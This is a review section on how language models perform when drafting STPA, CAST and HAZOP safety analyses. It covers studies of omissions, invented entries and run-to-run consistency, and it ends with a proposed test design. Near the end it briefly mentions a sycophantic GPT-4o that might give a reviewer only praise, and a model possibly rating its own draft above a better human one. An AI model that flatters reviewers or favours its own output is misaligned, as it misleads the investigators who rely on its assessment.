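*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines such checks with a language model. An engineer enters a description of the system and some candidate control actions, and the model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The program creates four slots for each control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague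 words ("adequate", "timely") and standards that aren't on a reference list. The program won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are gone or an engineer writes down a reason for overriding them. It also logs every request, so a reviewer can tell which model and settings produced a result.

Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to cause mistakes by a language model, such as inventing a citation. Adding 21 rules for hazard analysis to the prompt raised the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves and no outside safety engineers graded the answers.

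### A language model on the steps of CAST

Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 to analyse the 1990 accident on British Airways flight 5390, using nine steps of CAST as prompts. A cockpit window had blown out because a maintenance manager had fitted it with the wrong bolts. They checked the model's answers against the official report and a television documentary, and had to add to its answers for seven of the nine steps. In one place they say they produced the control structure entirely themselves, and in another they say the model produced part of it.

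The model produced three different control structures. The first covered only maintenance technicians and their procedures. The researchers then asked the model to include the airline's quality control and the aviation regulator, and the second structure was closer to their own but left out air traffic control. The third put air traffic control under the authority of the flight crew. Because the researchers changed their requests between attempts, these differences don't measure repeatability. Analysts who already know which controllers are missing have the least need of a draft, but the model included the organizations above the maintenance team only after the researchers named them.

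The only step that needed no correction was listing the safety constraints, and the model arguably got that wrong too. It gave 13 items, such as regular training, second-person checks and detailed audits. Most of these are repairs rather than restatements of the hazard. An analyst who accepted them would have chosen solutions before finding out why the existing controls had failed.

Fowler and colleagues found the analysis produced with ChatGPT 3.5 similar to the official report, particularly on weak oversight and fatigue. But the accident was 35 years old and widely described online, so the model may have repeated conclusions from its training data. It also got a part number wrong. The model was already outdated in 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with a newer one.

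### Drafting parts of an STPA

Early tests of language models on STPA gave discouraging results. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two, from 2023 and 2024, in which at most about half of a model's output was correct. They also cite *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), which used ChatGPT in the hope of making STPA less dependent on individual experts' opinions but found its results unreliable without human help. For accident analysis, *Artificial intelligence applications in aviation accident classification* (Ziakkas and Pechlivanis, 2023) found that ChatGPT handled linear accident models better than complex ones and could not analyse high and low levels at the same time. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini still failed to use systems thinking when they worked alone, or to build on their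 own earlier answers.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much higher scores from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They gave it losses, hazards and a finished control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes from the *STPA Handbook*. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the model's 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The second figure is too high because 22 of the scenarios concerned hazards from other systems, which the researchers had also given the model. The judges accepted all 22, including one about a satellite that could not collect scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. Excluding these leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50, or 54%. The handbook may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. The researchers asked for exactly 50 items of each kind and did not count what was missing, so the model could score highly despite serious omissions.

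The model did better at checking existing work. Given 75 possible links between hazards and losses from the handbook's examples, it found every link that Leveson and Thomas had recorded and suggested some extra ones. The handbook should have included at least one of the extras, which linked the hazard of exposing a non-patient to radiation with the loss of injuring a non-patient.

Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, did measure omissions. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to list every sensor and actuator (a part that acts on the physical process) in system descriptions from 100 patents. They used up to four differently worded prompts and pooled the answers. Then they asked the model up to four times whether each entry was real and whether it duplicated another. The table gives their averages, and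 the last column applies these to an imaginary patent with 20 real components.

| Procedure | Real components found | Share of entries that were correct | With 20 real components |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 66% | 57% | About 13, in a list of 23 |
| Two prompts, pooled | 88% | 33% | About 18, in a list of 53 |
| Four prompts, pooled | 92% | 17% | About 18, in a list of 109 |
| Four prompts, then four checks | 81% | 74% | About 16, in a list of 22 |

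Asking a second time helped far more than asking a third or fourth. Many of the wrong entries were second names for the same part, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". The checks removed most of these but also removed some real components. In a CAST analysis, a person should look through the rejected entries, since one of them could be the missing controller. Finding controllers in a company is probably harder than finding sensors in a patent, because a patent is supposed to describe the invention's parts, while a post-mortem may never mention the people who approved a release.

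People can reduce this problem by drawing the control structure first. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) does this for a machine-learning system and includes the data scientists who modify its models. It reports that language models were effective at working through STPA's checklist of ways those modifications could be unsafe, but it does not include a large-scale survey of the quality of the results.

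Models may also favour weak fixes. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports a test of language models on HAZOP, an older method in which engineers ask what would happen if each part of a process deviated from its design. Only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios were semantically valid, and the proposed safeguards were mostly procedures. After the chatbot incident, a model with the same tendency might recommend reminding product managers to read complaints carefully, which would still leave the release committee uninformed.

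### Whether repeated runs agree

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model draws the same control structure twice from the same accident evidence. The closest study, by Tetteh and colleagues, tested five models on a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. At an assumed two minutes per action, an engineer would need an hour and a half to check GPT-4o's list and about six hours to check Claude Sonnet 4's.

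When the researchers repeated the runs with four of the models, the length of each list was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of no more than 12% of the average in 11 of 12 cases. But lists of the same length can have different contents. In another experiment, the researchers had two models analyse the analysis tool itself, three times under each of five sets of instructions, and searched the results for 29 safety themes. With the full set of rules, the length varied least, by 2.4%, but the runs agreed least about which themes appeared (kappa 0.54), so a company that only counted findings would have misjudged their consistency. With no rules, the length varied by 18%, but kappa was 0.75.

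The rule for matching entries matters even more here than in the Sewol comparison. An early version of the tool matched entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. The researchers then switched to matching by shared words. Matching by meaning gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than matching by shared words. An agreement rate for two machine-written analyses is of little use unless the researchers explain how they matched the entries.

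### When everyone starts from the same draft

No published study appears to compare analysts who start from a machine-written draft with analysts who start without one. A draft would probably make analysts agree more, as a finished control structure may have done in the controlled CAST experiment, but everyone who reads the draft might repeat its mistakes.

Using several models is only a partial remedy. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes software for investigating faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Because AI agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits, the software gives the same incident to several agents that use different methods, and ranks a cause higher if they agree on it. This is reasonable when the agents make independent mistakes, but agents that read the same ticket will all lack whatever its writer left out, and agents that run on the same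 model may make similar mistakes. Given only the evidence that Analyst A used, five agents could agree that the missing test explained the whole chatbot incident.

CAST users could copy the software's requirement that each agent list the evidence for and against its explanation, along with predictions and open questions. A human analyst can check these more easily than a polished account of what happened.

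A model might also rate its own draft above a better diagram drawn by a person. Until someone has tested this, a company should not use the model to choose between them.

An AI developer has a further problem if it investigates a model with help from that same model. An analyst who had asked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to review a draft might have received only praise. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) applied STPA to engineers' use of language models and found risks both in the tools and in how people interact with them. They recommend checking the output and training the engineers, but note that these measures still need to be tested in practice.

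### Organizational causes

*Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* describes earlier programs that extract causes from reports, including one that searched construction injury reports for 102 preset conditions and outcomes. Others assign a code to each whole report. These programs can sort thousands of reports, but they can't identify a missing feedback link unless their preset categories include it.

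Language models can follow causes across a whole report, but researchers have mostly not asked them to find the kind of causes that CAST looks for. *Construction Occupational Accident Analysis Performed by a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a model that could sort a Swedish contractor's accidents into a diagram of causes and consequences when given worked examples. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset for extracting causes from construction reports, reviews earlier schemes, including STAMP, and describes them as often too theoretical or too narrow for this task.

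Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used an aviation classification whose upper levels cover supervision and the organization. They asked a model to infer only the lower levels, which cover the pilot's unsafe acts and the conditions behind them, from witness accounts. Witnesses to a light aircraft crash would seldom know about supervision or the organization.

Past accident reports can correct a language model's guesses. In *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a model without access to past records attributed an explosion to alcohol vapour because the crew had been drinking. When given records of similar accidents, it correctly identified propane. This is one of two examples the researchers chose to show, so it doesn't indicate how often the method works. A model given a company's old post-mortems might also return mostly technical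 causes, because most post-mortems describe those.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, provide the best evidence on newer models. They took finished documents in six fields, including safety investigation and IT operations, and removed the conclusions and causal claims. Fifteen models then proposed explanations from the remaining facts. Another model compared the results in pairs, which included an unlabeled set of hypotheses derived from the original report. In safety investigation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above the report's set and Claude Opus 4.6 just below it. In IT operations, both Claude models and GPT-5.4 ranked above it.

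The best models of early 2026 could suggest explanations that looked at least as good as those in an expert's report. But the judge scored qualities such as grounding, breadth and usefulness, and none of the six criteria measured whether the explanation was true. The experts had also already chosen the facts in the reports, which the models read with the conclusions removed. If the experts never asked who received users' complaints, the models would not have that information either.

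It is less clear whether a capable model would notice the gap. Tetteh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analyse a code-review tool. The tool's description did not mention logging or tracking model versions, but the analysis called for both. The prompt already included rules about logging and versions, so the models may not have identified the missing controls on their own. In a separate test with weaker models, the researchers left one part of their own tool out of a short description, and the related safety theme did not appear in the analysis.

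### Interviews and internal records

All of these tests used written material that had already been gathered. Language models can help with some of that work. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Accident Investigation* (Pu, Chauhan and colleagues) describes a project, run partly by staff at an American steelworks, to help people write, file and cross-reference safety reports. Sidhu and colleagues mention that Simon Mylius used language models to suggest causes of AI incidents from published reports, as part of a fault-tree analysis. Neither project replaces an interview with the person who made a decision.

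System logs are not enough either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An AI agent with access to a company's messages and documents might find that product management was counting complaints for a monthly summary, but it could not find out what the release committee believed on the third day if nobody had written it down. The company would also have to decide whether to let the agent read private messages and users' conversations.

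Using a language model to draft interview questions is safer than using it to produce findings, because a poor question wastes only a few minutes of an interview, while a wrong finding that sounds convincing could end the investigation. An analyst could first list who might have ended the incident sooner, then give the model the timeline and ask who else could have done so and what they would have needed to know.

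### An adequate test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on a full CAST analysis of an AI incident. An adequate test would use a staged incident, which no model could have seen during training. The researchers would prepare logs, messages and a post-mortem, and brief people to play the staff, who would reveal certain facts only when asked. Because the researchers designed the incident, they would know which controllers mattered. A staged incident is tidier than a real one, so they should repeat the test on an unpublished real incident, with experienced investigators providing the reference analysis.

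Sixty recently trained analysts, in three groups of 20, would each work alone. One group would get no draft, another would get the model's best draft, and the third would get the same draft with one important controller deliberately removed. All 60 would draw their own control structures and choose whom to interview.

The third group would show whether analysts repeat a draft's mistakes. Suppose 16 of the 20 unaided analysts include the release committee, but only 8 of the 20 whose draft omits it do. If the draft had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. Such a gap would mean that the draft had halved an analyst's chance of finding the committee, even if everyone in the group agreed closely on everything else.

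Graders who don't know which group an analyst was in would record:

- the controllers and feedback links that each analyst found, missed or invented
- organizational causes, separately from technical ones
- how far the analysts agreed, and how often they agreed on something false
- the changes each analyst recommended
- the hours spent, including time spent checking the draft

Graders should check any finding that is missing from the reference analysis against the evidence before they mark it wrong.

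The researchers should also run the model alone at least ten times on identical evidence and prompts, and compare the boxes and arrows it produces. This part needs no volunteers and would cost little. Tetteh and colleagues spent only tens of dollars on all their model runs, so a company could try it on its most recent incident before deciding whether to give its analysts a draft from the model.
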